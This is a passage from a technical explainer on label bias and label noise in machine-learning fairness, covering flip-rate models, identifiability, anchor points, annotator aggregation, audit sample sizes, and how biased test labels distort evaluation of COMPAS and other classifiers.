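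The order of the two stages matters too. Suppose a credit bureau gets 10% of its reports wrong, and a prejudiced officer then refuses 21% of the applicants from the poorer neighbourhood who look creditworthy. The officer approves 711 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants from that neighbourhood and 79 of every 1,000 who would not repay, compared with 100 of every 1,000 who would not repay in the richer neighbourhood. A lower rate of undeserved approvals in the sensitive group therefore suggests that the bias came last. An auditor who missed this and applied the original formula would estimate β at 0.24 instead of 0.21.

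Comparing error rates rather than counts is also important, because symmetric noise can produce very unequal counts. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants would repay, symmetric noise of 10% produces 90 undeserved approvals and 10 undeserved refusals.

Knowing the rates of prejudice and random error exactly doesn't reveal which applicants were victims of prejudice. Of the 268 creditworthy applicants with a refusal on file, the refusal is due to prejudice for 189 and to a random mistake for 79, but nothing in the files distinguishes the two groups. A method can correct for noise on average and still not indicate which individual predictions are wrong, a general problem that *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "lottery of mistakes".

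Without an audited sample, one can look for the same signature by using a model's predictions in place of the true labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* does this for outlines that annotators draw on images. It trains models on part of the data, applies them to the rest, and finds pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the annotation. It then compares groups on how common these conflicts are and on a score for whether annotators tended to draw too much or too little. A score near zero can mean few errors or many that cancel out, and the model's own mistakes can look like annotation errors.

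### What symmetric noise leaves intact

When both flip rates equal ε, the formula for the observed probability becomes:

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the same expression. With ε at 0.10, true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.82, 0.58 and 0.5, so the ranking and the 0.5 cut-off stay the same.

Diochnos gives a short proof that a classifier with true error rate r has an error rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)r when measured against labels with noise rate ε. With 10% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have error rates of 14% and 18%. A developer who picks the one with fewer apparent errors still picks the better one, given enough data. The main drawback is the need for more data. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going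 from 10% noise to 40% multiplies it by 16.

More data does nothing about bias. In the two-stage example, q = 0.10 + 0.632p for applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, and it passes 0.5 only when p is above 0.63. That is the same cut-off as for a bias rate of 0.21 without noise, because noise that comes after the bias leaves a probability of 0.5 where it was. Zhu and colleagues show where the cut-off on q should be:

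0.5 − (f10 − f01) / 2

This is 0.5 for the richer neighbourhood and 0.5 − 0.168/2 = 0.416 for the poorer one. Only the difference between the two flip rates matters here.

Experiments suggest that the practical difference is large. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data. Even weak bias had a sizeable effect on fairness, and label bias did more damage than underrepresentation. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out of the training data entirely gave better equal opportunity results than including it.

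The usual advice to give the model all available information also holds when the label error is pure noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for a proxy that equals the true outcome plus an independent random error. Such an error shifts the proxy's expected value by the same constant for everyone, so extra features that improve predictions of the proxy don't make predictions of the true outcome worse.

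Their proposition suits numerical outcomes better than yes-or-no labels, because the error in a yes-or-no label depends on the true value (a 1 can only become a 0, and a 0 can only become a 1). But the conclusion also holds for flipped labels if each flip rate is the same for everyone and the two rates add up to less than one. In that case, the mean squared error against the true label falls whenever a new feature spreads the true probabilities further apart, whereas under systematic bias an extra feature can make predictions worse.

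### When noise is unfair

This assumes that the noise is equal across groups. Suppose instead that the richer neighbourhood's labels are accurate and the poorer one's have symmetric noise of 0.3, perhaps because its paperwork is in worse condition. For applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, q = 0.3 + 0.4p, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If the bank lends only at 0.8 or above, it will reject all of them, even those who are certain to repay. This happens even though nobody was prejudiced and positive and negative labels were equally likely to be flipped.

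At a cut-off of 0.5, the same noise would change no decisions. It makes everyone in the group look more average than they are, which hurts the strongest applicants and helps the weakest. Like one-sided bias, it can put applicants from different neighbourhoods in the wrong order.

This noise also reproduces the bank's original figures. If 600 of 1,000 applicants would repay, 30% symmetric noise yields as many approvals as a one-sided bias of 10%:

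| | Approvals among the 600 who would repay | Approvals among the 400 who would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% bias, no noise | 540 | 0 | 540 |
| 30% symmetric noise, no bias | 420 | 120 | 540 |

The gap between 54% and 60% is therefore not evidence of one-sided bias, even for someone who is sure the base rates are equal. The 120 undeserved approvals would distinguish random noise from one-sided bias, but only an audit would reveal them. Whether the noise hurts the group on average depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 40%, the same noise would raise the group's recorded approvals to 46%.

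Noise in one group's labels can also undermine attempts to make a classifier fair. Wang and colleagues used Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, and flipped 30% of the women's labels at random in both directions. They then required equal true positive rates for women and men. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels were unchanged. Many women labelled positive were really negative, so even a good classifier appeared to have a low true positive rate for women, and the constraint pushed it towards classifying almost everyone as positive.

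### How much noise is too much?

Nearly all of this theory assumes that f10 + f01 < 1. The condition is easy to misread as a requirement that most labels be correct. Rearranging it gives a better idea of what it means:

1 − f10 > f01

The left side is the probability that a true positive gets a positive record, and the right side is the probability that a true negative gets one. The condition therefore requires a positive record to be at least some evidence of a true positive. It holds if officers refuse 70% of creditworthy applicants and approve 10% of the others, because the two approval rates are then 0.3 and 0.1.

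As Diochnos points out, one of the two rates can exceed one half, for example when an earlier model assigned the labels and is usually wrong about some kinds of case. Nagaraj and colleagues make the stricter assumption that every flip rate is below one half. For symmetric noise, both conditions reduce to ε < 0.5.

In the two-stage model, 1 − f10 − f01 equals (1 − β)(1 − 2ε), so the condition holds whenever the bias falls short of total exclusion (β < 1) and the noise rate ε is below one half. But meeting the condition may not help much in practice. With β at 0.9 and ε at 0.10, true probabilities from 0 to 1 shrink to observed probabilities between 0.10 and 0.18. The order is still correct, but detecting it would take a very large dataset.

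The condition has to hold within each group, and if the flip rates vary with the features, Zhu and colleagues require it to hold for every combination of features. A bank's records could be informative overall but misleading for one type of applicant. The recorded labels alone are not enough to confirm that the condition holds, because files with 10% symmetric noise look exactly like files in which the true classes are swapped and 90% of the labels are wrong.

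## Can the flip rates be learned from the biased data alone?

In general they can't, because different combinations of base rate and flip rate can produce the same records. Suppose a second bank approved 50% of applicants from the richer neighbourhood and 30% from the poorer one. Suppose also that the richer neighbourhood's records are accurate, and that the only errors in the poorer neighbourhood's records are creditworthy people whom prejudiced officers refused. The 30% is then the poorer neighbourhood's base rate multiplied by 1 − β, and many pairs of base rate and β give that product.

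| Base rate in the poorer neighbourhood | Bias rate β | Source of the 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | All prejudice |
| 40% | 0.25 | Half prejudice, half a real difference |
| 30% | 0 | All a real difference |

A base rate of 60% with a β of 0.5 fits the data equally well, and so does the extreme case in which everyone would repay and β is 0.7. More files would make the estimate of the 30% more precise but wouldn't show which of these combinations is right. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, so β isn't identifiable here because a range of values remains possible.

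### How far the features help

Features narrow the range of possible flip rates. Suppose the poorer neighbourhood's applicants fall into three kinds based on their files, each with a different observed approval rate q. Dividing q by 1 − β gives the true repayment probability p under each account of the bias.

| | Share of applicants | Observed q | p if β = 0 | p if β = 0.25 | p if β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
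| Strong | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 40% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A β above 0.40 would give the strong applicants a repayment probability above one, so the data rule it out. Everything below that fits equally well. For one-sided flips the rule is

β ≤ 1 − (highest observed probability)

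Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove upper limits on the flip rates when errors occur in both directions. The rate f10 cannot exceed the lowest observed probability of a negative label, and f01 cannot exceed the lowest observed probability of a positive one. In the example, these limits are 0.40 and 0.15, and every pair of rates within them fits the files exactly.

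A bank that lends only at 75% or above would turn away the entire neighbourhood if it assumes β is 0, but would lend to the strong fifth if it assumes β is 0.25 or 0.40.

This is why Adriaensen and colleagues choose not to learn the rates. Their method trains a classifier together with a flip table, which the optimisation routine could easily adjust too. But training compares only q with the recorded labels, so all three columns of p would then get the same loss. The best-fitting classifier would no longer be unique, and some of those that fit equally well could be biased.

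They rely here on *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022), which is about learning from positive and unlabelled data. The bank's approvals are the labelled positives, and its refusals are the unlabelled cases, some of which are really positive. The propensity score is the chance that a positive case gets its label, which equals 1 − β.

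Gerych and colleagues show that infinitely many combinations of propensity scores and class probabilities fit the same data equally well. One of them is the trivial solution, in which every positive case is already labelled positive. In the loan example, this is the column with β = 0. Training could therefore produce a classifier that reproduces the officers' prejudice, and no other solution would have a lower loss.

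The theorem covers propensity scores that can vary in any way with the features. A flip table with one rate per group is much simpler, and a single extra assumption can be enough to identify its rates.

### Equal base rates

The quickest way to determine the flip rate is to assume that both neighbourhoods have the same base rate, which requires no new data. The flip rate is then 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40, as in the first row of the opening table. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) builds this assumption into a model with a hidden fair label.

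Blum and Stangl adopt this assumption partly because it avoids known conflicts between accuracy and fairness criteria. They concede that it may not be realistic everywhere, but they argue that, for some alleged crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups even though the crimes are about equally common in each. That is a good argument for those crimes, but evidence described by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that it doesn't apply to violent crimes.

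If the poorer neighbourhood's true base rate is 40%, the assumption puts β at 0.40 instead of 0.25 and inflates every repayment probability by a quarter. Applicants with an 80% chance of repaying would look certain to repay. The error can also go the other way, because equal rates in the population don't guarantee equal rates among the people in a dataset. People who expect prejudice may apply only when their finances are excellent, which could raise the base rate among the neighbourhood's applicants to, say, 60%. The true β would then be 0.50, and the assumption would understate it.

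The files can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If strong applicants had an observed approval rate of 0.70, β could be at most 0.30 and the base rate at most 43%. Under this model, the base rate could not equal the richer neighbourhood's 50%.

A more careful version assumes only that applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay in both neighbourhoods, much as Favier and colleagues assume for men and women with the same degree. If the richer neighbourhood's records are accurate, the poorer neighbourhood's approval rate for applicants with the same features is 1 − β times the richer neighbourhood's, even when the base rates differ. But if both neighbourhoods' records may contain errors in both directions, the comparison gives only two equations for four unknown flip rates.

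### People who are certain to be positive

Another way to determine β is to find a kind of applicant who is certain to repay. For these applicants p is 1, so q is 1 − f10, and the flip rate can be calculated directly from the files. Machine-learning researchers call such a case an anchor point. Under this assumption, the limit that Liu and Tao prove becomes an estimate, with f10 equal to one minus the highest observed probability. If the bank's strong applicants are certain to repay, β is 0.40. An applicant who is certain to default identifies f01 in the same way.

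Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, reach essentially the same condition by asking when two contaminated sets of cases, the recorded positives and the recorded negatives, can be traced back to a unique pair of pure ones. The proportions of contamination in the two sets must add up to less than one, and the true classes must be "mutually irreducible", meaning that neither class's distribution of features can be described as a mixture containing some of the other's. They also prove that the solution meeting these conditions is the one with the most label noise that the data allow.

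That last result is a reason for caution when applying the anchor method to label bias. The method always picks the largest β consistent with the data, which in effect means assuming as much prejudice as possible. If strong applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and β is 0.25, their observed rate is 0.60 and the method estimates β as 0.40. The estimate is also 0.40 if they have a 60% chance of repaying and there is no prejudice.

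Liu and Tao consider anchor points easy to find, because cases far from the boundary between the classes are likely to be nearly certain. This is plausible for the application Blanchard and colleagues had in mind, a detector that distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays. It is much less plausible for loans, since anyone can lose a job or fall ill. The condition can fail even in simple textbook cases. If credit scores follow a bell curve in both classes but the defaulters' scores are more spread out, there are some defaulters at every score, so no score guarantees repayment. Blanchard and colleagues note that the resulting error shrinks very fast as the two curves move apart.

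The richer neighbourhood offers a rough check. If its records are accurate and even its best applicants have an approval rate of 0.80, probably no applicants in the poorer neighbourhood would be certain of approval if the labels were fair. The method also depends on the highest value of an estimated curve. With few strong applicants, that value may be high by chance, which would make the estimate of β too small.

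### What the officers could see

The literature on positive and unlabelled data classifies these problems by what the labelling depends on. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) sets out three categories. Under "selected completely at random", every positive case has the same chance of a label. Under "selected at random", a positive case's chance of a label depends only on its attributes. Everything else is "selected not at random". A bias rate that depends only on the neighbourhood falls under "selected at random", and within a single neighbourhood it falls under "selected completely at random".

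None of these categories identifies β by itself. Bekker and colleagues point out that missing labels can always mean either that positives are rare or that positives are rarely labelled, and that the usual remedies all attribute as many missing labels as possible to the labelling process. These remedies are stronger or weaker versions of the anchor assumption.

If prejudice also depends on a few known attributes, the analyst can estimate a rate for each part of the data, but each part needs its own anchor. For example, the officer who judged strong applicants correctly refused half of the creditworthy borderline ones. Borderline applicants had a 60% chance of repaying, so none was certain to repay and could serve as an anchor. The method would therefore report a flip rate of 0.70 for them instead of 0.50. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*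 (2018) suggests that this requirement can be relaxed if both the labelling probability and the true probability change smoothly from one part to the next. If prejudice can depend on every feature in an arbitrary way, anchors don't help the analyst estimate the flip rates.

Gerych and colleagues propose two ways to handle that last situation. One is to assume that the features completely determine the true class. Then every positive case is an anchor, and its propensity score is its observed probability of having a label. This assumption suits photographs better than forecasts of what people will do, because an object is either in the picture or not.

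The other is to assume that the propensity score is proportional to the true probability, so that obvious positives are the likeliest to get a label, and that at least one case is certain. If the score is k × p, then q = k × p², and k is the highest observed q. The three kinds of applicants show how much depends on this choice:

| | Observed q | p if β is constant and strong applicants are certain | p if labelling is proportional to p and strong applicants are certain |
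|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both columns fit the files perfectly and use the same anchor, but one gives the neighbourhood a base rate of 50% and the other 68%. Gerych and colleagues' experiments also show that the wrong choice can lead to larger errors. On a set of photographs where positives received labels with arbitrary probabilities, the estimated propensity scores were off by an average of 0.13 under the method that assumes complete certainty and 0.31 under the proportional method.

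A third option is to assume a shape for both curves. *Joint estimation of posterior probability and propensity score function* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the true probability and the propensity score become identifiable if both follow a logistic curve, the standard S-shape for probabilities. This result depends on the assumed shape, and there is no particular reason to expect prejudice to follow it. Because q is the product of the two curves, swapping them leaves q unchanged, so the analyst still has to specify which is which.

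An error in β matters more in one direction than the other. Suppose a correction weights each approval by one over the estimated propensity score. If the true score is 0.75, the correction counts the group's positives 25% too heavily with an estimate of 0.60 and 17% too lightly with an estimate of 0.90. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimated scores to do more damage, and *PUe* (2026) warns that the distortion can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero. An anchor method without a true anchor underestimates the score.

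### Several annotators for each case

If several people label every case independently, their disagreements contain information about their error rates. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating those rates. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

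Three annotators are just enough to estimate the flip rates. Their yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, and because the shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each annotator's two error rates. An analyst has to estimate these separately for each group and assume that the annotators are better than chance overall, since otherwise swapping the two classes would fit the data equally well.

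The Dawid–Skene method can recover the officers' error rates only if their errors are independent. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and three officers each refuse 40% of those 500 and all of the others. If the wrongful refusals are independent, the officers will disagree about 360 applicants, and the error rates can be inferred from the pattern of disagreement. If instead all three hold the same prejudice and refuse the same 200 of the 500, they will never disagree, and the method will estimate an error rate of zero for each officer and a base rate of 30% rather than the true 50%.

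Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) examine the fairness of such methods in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They prove that, if a large enough share of annotators are good, the gap between groups in the majority vote converges exponentially fast to the gap in the true labels. If the good annotators are right at least 70% of the time and the rest may be wrong every time, the guarantee requires more than 71% of the crowd to be good. The theory also assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on true positives and true negatives, so it doesn't cover one-sided bias, where annotators mislabel only true positives.

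Small crowds can do worse than individual annotators. In a simulation by Singer and colleagues, majority voting amplified the gap between groups when there were fewer than 15 annotators. Real datasets often have that few, and one that they used, a collection of online comments, had a median of four labels per comment. Their upper bound on the majority vote's gap also grows with the size of the crowd when all annotators are biased in the same direction, although the actual gap may be smaller than the bound. When most of the simulated annotators were unreliable, majority voting failed to converge, while the Dawid–Skene method still converged to some extent.

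### Borrowing the rate or measuring it

Adriaensen and colleagues suggest setting the flip rates from research that quantifies a bias, where it exists. In the one-sided model, a survey that estimates the sensitive group's base rate is enough, because β = 1 − (recorded rate ÷ surveyed rate). The result is sensitive to the survey's accuracy. If the poorer neighbourhood's recorded rate is 30% and the survey puts its base rate between 40% and 50%, β is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.40. The survey must also cover the same kind of people and the same outcome as the dataset. Drug-use surveys, for instance, depend on honest answers and may count conduct that would never lead to an arrest.

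The most direct solution is to measure β in an audited sample. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate the necessary sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. To get within a margin d of the true rate with confidence γ, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2d²)

With a margin of 0.10 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.02, or about 184 cases. A margin of 0.05 requires 738, since halving the margin quadruples the required sample. The inequality holds for any true rate, so it is conservative. The usual normal approximation gives about 96 cases for a margin of 0.10.

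But all 184 must be true positives from the sensitive group, and the auditor doesn't know in advance who they are. The audit has to cover about 370 members of the group if half the group would repay, and more than 1,800 if a tenth would. Estimating the whole flip table takes a sample of this kind for each of its four cells, and each sample has to grow to about 254 for all four estimates to be within 0.10 at once with 95% confidence.

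Audits tend to have too few examples in the smaller cells. Adriaensen and colleagues use a dataset of 856 students. The true label is whether a student passed an exam, and the biased label is a prediction by annotators whom researchers had primed against boys. Only 67 girls and 82 boys failed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated rates of undeserved "pass" predictions could be off by about 0.17 for girls and 0.15 for boys. Leaving those rates out of the model improved its predictions, and Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimation error as one possible reason.

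They also report that small errors in the assumed rate do little harm in synthetic data with a true bias rate of 0.3. But an error of 0.10 can still matter to individuals. For someone with an observed probability of 0.45, a β of 0.2 implies a 56% chance of repaying and a β of 0.4 implies 75%. When no audit is possible, one can still calculate how much a model's fairness scores could vary over the plausible range of β.

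How the auditor chooses the cases matters as much as how many there are. Checking only refusals gives the share of refusals that were wrong, not β. With a base rate of 50% and a β of 0.40, for example, 29% of refusals are wrong (200 of every 700). A bank normally learns whether people repay only if it has lent them money, so its repayment data contain nobody who was wrongly refused. To audit refusals, it would have to lend to a random selection of the people it wants to turn away.

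### Who decides what is true?

For loans, the true label eventually becomes known. For the students, the exam result serves as the true label, if one accepts the exam. Adriaensen and colleagues explicitly set aside any historical bias in who passes. In their experiment with photographs of celebrities, the label is whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Earlier researchers had found such labels subjective and inconsistent, and had produced a cleaned version, which serves as the truth, though it also consists of human judgements, made more carefully.

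The difficulty is greater for hate speech, where Singer and colleagues describe the truth as inherently subjective and note that annotators' backgrounds can shape the labels. An auditor with the same outlook as the original annotators will mostly agree with them and find little bias. People who speak the dialect in question may label a phrase more accurately because they know better what it means, but they may also draw the line between rude and hateful in a different place, and that difference is not a matter of accuracy.

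Suppose the original annotators marked 300 of 1,000 comments in a dialect as harmless. Two panels both agree with those 300, but one marks another 100 as harmless and the other marks another 200. The bias rate is 0.25 by the first panel's standard and 0.40 by the second's. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together, so whoever commissions the audit has to decide, and state, whose standard the classifier should follow.

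## How can a model be judged when the test labels are biased too?

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, which is a portion of the records kept out of training. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training cases, but it doesn't reveal label bias, because the same officers assigned both the training and test labels.

The strong candidates from the poorer neighbourhood in the earlier example have an 80% chance of repaying but, with a bias rate of 0.4, only a 48% chance of having an approval on file. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 of them, and one classifier approves them all while another rejects them all.

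| | Right about repayment | Agrees with the files |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 800 | 480 |
| Rejects everyone | 200 | 520 |

A developer who relies on test accuracy will choose the classifier that is wrong about 800 people, and a fairness score can favour the same classifier. Suppose the test set also has 1,000 equally strong candidates from the richer neighbourhood, with accurate records, and both classifiers approve all of them. Measured against the records, the fair classifier is 80% accurate for the richer neighbourhood and 48% accurate for the poorer one, a gap of 32 points, although its real accuracy is 80% for both. The unfair classifier has a measured gap of only 28 points, so it scores better on fairness as well as accuracy, even though its real gap is 60 points.

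Label bias in the test set can give the worse classifier the better score, whereas symmetric noise leaves the better classifier ahead. An evaluator facing label bias can either calculate how far the scores might be wrong or find test cases with known true labels.

### Hidden reoffenders

Fogliato and colleagues take the first approach for the risk scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. The positive label, rearrest, is again the unfavourable one. The hidden positives are in the favoured group and are White defendants who reoffended without getting caught. A false positive is someone the tool rated high risk who did not reoffend, and a false negative is a reoffender it rated low risk.

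A confusion table divides people by recorded outcome and predicted outcome. Each p below is a share of all White defendants; its first digit gives the recorded outcome and its second gives the predicted one. Some people without a rearrest are hidden reoffenders, meaning they reoffended but were not rearrested. α0 is the share of all White defendants who are hidden reoffenders rated low-risk, and α1 is the share who are hidden reoffenders rated high-risk.

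| | Rated low risk (Ŷ = 0) | Rated high risk (Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: no rearrest (Ỹ = 0) | p00 | p01 |
| Observed: rearrest (Ỹ = 1) | p10 | p11 |
| True: did not reoffend (Y = 0) | p00 − α0 | p01 − α1 |
| True: reoffended (Y = 1) | p10 + α0 | p11 + α1 |

The total, α = α0 + α1, is the share of all White defendants who are hidden reoffenders. It differs from the flip rate, which is the share of White *reoffenders* who are hidden. The analyst can't determine α from arrest records, so they run a sensitivity analysis, trying a range of values to see how large α has to be to overturn a conclusion.

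The true rates follow from the table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.

True false positive rate = (p01 − α1) / (p00 + p01 − α)

True false negative rate = (p10 + α0) / (p10 + p11 + α)

True PPV = (p11 + α1) / (p01 + p11)

For a given α, the only unknown is how the hidden reoffenders divide between the two ratings. Giving all of them a low-risk rating (α1 = 0) and then all of them a high-risk rating (α1 = α) produces the limits, as long as α is no larger than p00 or p01:

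(p01 − α) / (p00 + p01 − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p01 / (p00 + p01 − α)

p10 / (p10 + p11 + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p10 + α) / (p10 + p11 + α)

p11 / (p01 + p11) ≤ true PPV ≤ (p11 + α) / (p01 + p11)

These bounds are sharp, meaning that each one is the true value under some possible arrangement of hidden reoffenders. Narrowing them requires an assumption about who gets caught.

### The COMPAS dispute

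In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Critics replied that unequal error rates are not evidence of racial bias. An imperfect tool can't equalise both its error rates and its predictive values across groups with different rearrest rates, so many people attribute the error-rate gaps to those differences.

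In that case, the gaps might disappear if both groups really reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting α to 0.12, which raises the White reoffence rate to the rate recorded for Black defendants. The observed false positive and false negative rates for White defendants were 0.23 and 0.48. For example, if the police rearrested 400 of 1,000 White defendants (a round number for illustration), the tool rated 138 of the other 600 high risk and 192 of the 400 low risk. Setting α to 0.12 adds 120 hidden reoffenders.

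| Share of hidden reoffenders rated high risk | True false positive rate | True false negative rate | True PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| 23% | 23% | 55% | 68% |
| 52% | 16% | 48% | 78% |
| All | 4% | 37% | 95% |

The White false positive rate was already the lower of the two groups' rates, so the racial gap widens if the true White rate is below 23%. The White false negative rate was already the higher, so that gap widens if the true White rate is above 48%. Both gaps widen when the share in the first column is between 23% and 52%, and outside that range one widens while the other narrows. Fogliato and colleagues found that the disparities were larger than observed for most ways of placing the hidden reoffenders, and that no placement could equalise both true error rates at the cut-off in use. ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS would therefore still have applied if the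 two groups had reoffended at equal rates.

The false negative gap would narrow only if the tool rated hidden reoffenders high-risk more often than it did those the police caught. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also simulated cases in which the chance of getting caught rises or falls with a person's risk. The hidden reoffenders were spread across the high-risk and low-risk ratings, so the ends of the bounds are probably too pessimistic.

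Two conclusions hold however many hidden reoffenders there are and however the tool rated them. The true PPV for White defendants is at least as high as the observed one, because any hidden reoffenders rated high risk were correct predictions counted as false alarms. The two error-rate gaps also can't both be smaller than observed. The false positive gap narrows only if the tool rated less than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high risk, and the false negative gap only if it rated more than 52% high risk. The same argument applies to any tool that rates rearrested people high risk more often than others.

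Even these conclusions assume that no arrests were false and that the records of Black defendants are complete. If both groups have hidden reoffenders, the bounds still hold for each group separately, but comparing the groups requires an assumption about how many each has.

### When the recorded error rate is right

The 52% row of the table shows the special case in which every White reoffender has the same chance of escaping arrest, whatever their features. The hidden reoffenders are then a random sample of all White reoffenders, so the tool rates the same share of hidden and rearrested reoffenders high risk, and the false negative rate measured on arrests is correct. The true PPV is the observed PPV divided by one minus the flip rate, which is the chance that a reoffender escapes arrest. Here the flip rate is 120/520, or about 23%, so the true PPV is 0.60/0.77, or 78%, as in the table.

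By the same reasoning, if loan officers wrongly refuse creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood at a constant rate, the approved applicants are a random sample of everyone there who would repay. An auditor can then measure the true positive rate on the biased files and use it to check equal opportunity. This method fails for a classifier that reproduces the bank's files exactly, because its predictions depend on which creditworthy applicants the officers refused. It also fails when the officers' prejudice depends on the applicant's features.

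### Ranking and calibration

Other measures are also sensitive to label bias. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. When measured on arrests, the AUC is about 0.69 for both groups. If α is 0.05, the true AUC for White defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76. If α is 0.12, it could be between 0.51 (barely better than chance) and 0.84.

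A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. COMPAS passes a statistical test of this when the outcome is rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues show that it would fail if 20 White reoffenders had not been rearrested and all of them had scored 8 out of 10. If at most a tenth of the White reoffenders at any score could be missed in this way, it would take 30 to make COMPAS fail.

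These are worst cases, which assume that the hidden reoffenders are where they would weaken the result most. When the researchers instead used the anchor method to estimate a constant flip rate for each group and corrected for it, COMPAS still passed a calibration test. However, they consider the method's assumption unlikely to hold here. COMPAS may well be calibrated despite the label bias, but this can't be established from rearrest data.

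A risk tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders, who were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. But the tool would be calibrated if 1,001 White offenders with the right mix of scores had reoffended without being arrested, which is only 6.9% of White reoffenders. Lowering White offenders' scores to correct the tool might therefore add a bias rather than remove one.

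Fogliato and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on the COMPAS data with and without a fairness constraint. For two methods that aim for equal true positive rates, some arrangement of hidden reoffenders could make the true error rates equal once α exceeded 0.08. For an unconstrained classifier, and for COMPAS with a higher cut-off, no arrangement could do so at any α up to 0.2. This favours the constrained methods, but it shows only that they might be fair, and finding out whether they are requires true labels.

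### Students with two sets of labels

Lenders and Calders (2023) created a dataset for this purpose in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*. It is the student data that Adriaensen and colleagues later used. Lenders and Calders started with public records of secondary-school students, which include exam grades and details such as study time and alcohol consumption. They treated the exam results as fair because every student sat the exam and the pass rates were similar (84% for girls and 81% for boys).

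*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes in full the experiment that produced the biased labels. Participants read short profiles of eight students, ranked them by expected performance and predicted their grades. Some participants first saw examples of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. Others saw a graph suggesting that risk factors such as absences hurt boys more than girls, and a third group saw neither. Bias against boys was likely even without such priming, because participants in a pilot study gave some students lower grades when otherwise identical profiles listed them as boys rather than girls.

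Lenders and Calders turned the rankings into labels by marking the bottom two students in each set of eight as fails and the top two as passes. The middle four apparently kept their real results.

| | Passed the exam | Of these, labelled "fail" | Failed the exam | Of these, labelled "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 361 | 54 (15%) | 67 | 17 (25%) |
| Boys | 346 | 105 (30%) | 82 | 7 (9%) |

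With the biased labels, the pass rate is 76% for girls and 58% for boys, so a real gap of 3.5 points became one of about 18. Boys were more often wrongly labelled as failing, and girls were more often wrongly labelled as passing.

The label errors also depend on students' other features. Participants tended to give a "fail" label to students who studied for less than two hours or drank a lot. Among the heaviest drinkers, 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys were labelled "fail" despite passing the exam. Boys received more of these wrong labels overall, partly because more of them fitted the stereotype of a bad student. A flip table with one rate for boys and one for girls would not capture this pattern, and researchers who test their methods by flipping labels at random will not reproduce it.

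Lenders and Calders used the data to compare four methods for making classifiers fair. Two, massaging and situation testing, change the training labels before training. The other two, a "meta-fair" algorithm and exponentiated gradient reduction, build a requirement of equal pass rates into training. Lenders and Calders trained all four on the biased labels and scored them on held-out students, once against the biased labels and once against the real exam results.

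When tested on the biased labels, massaging and the reduction method appeared to work, narrowing the gap between boys and girls with an acceptable loss of accuracy. When tested on the exam results, they still narrowed the gap but were less accurate than no intervention at all. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the classifiers predicted passes for more boys, but not reliably for the boys who had actually passed. Situation testing did better, especially when combined with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier. The meta-fair algorithm had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap. Adriaensen and colleagues likewise note that competing methods wrongly appear better on the biased student labels.

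The ranking of methods may not hold on other data, because the experiment used only one dataset, the results varied with the type of classifier, and the methods ran on their default settings. The warning about evaluation is more general, because a developer with only the biased labels could not have known that massaging had made the predictions less accurate.

### Outlines of faces

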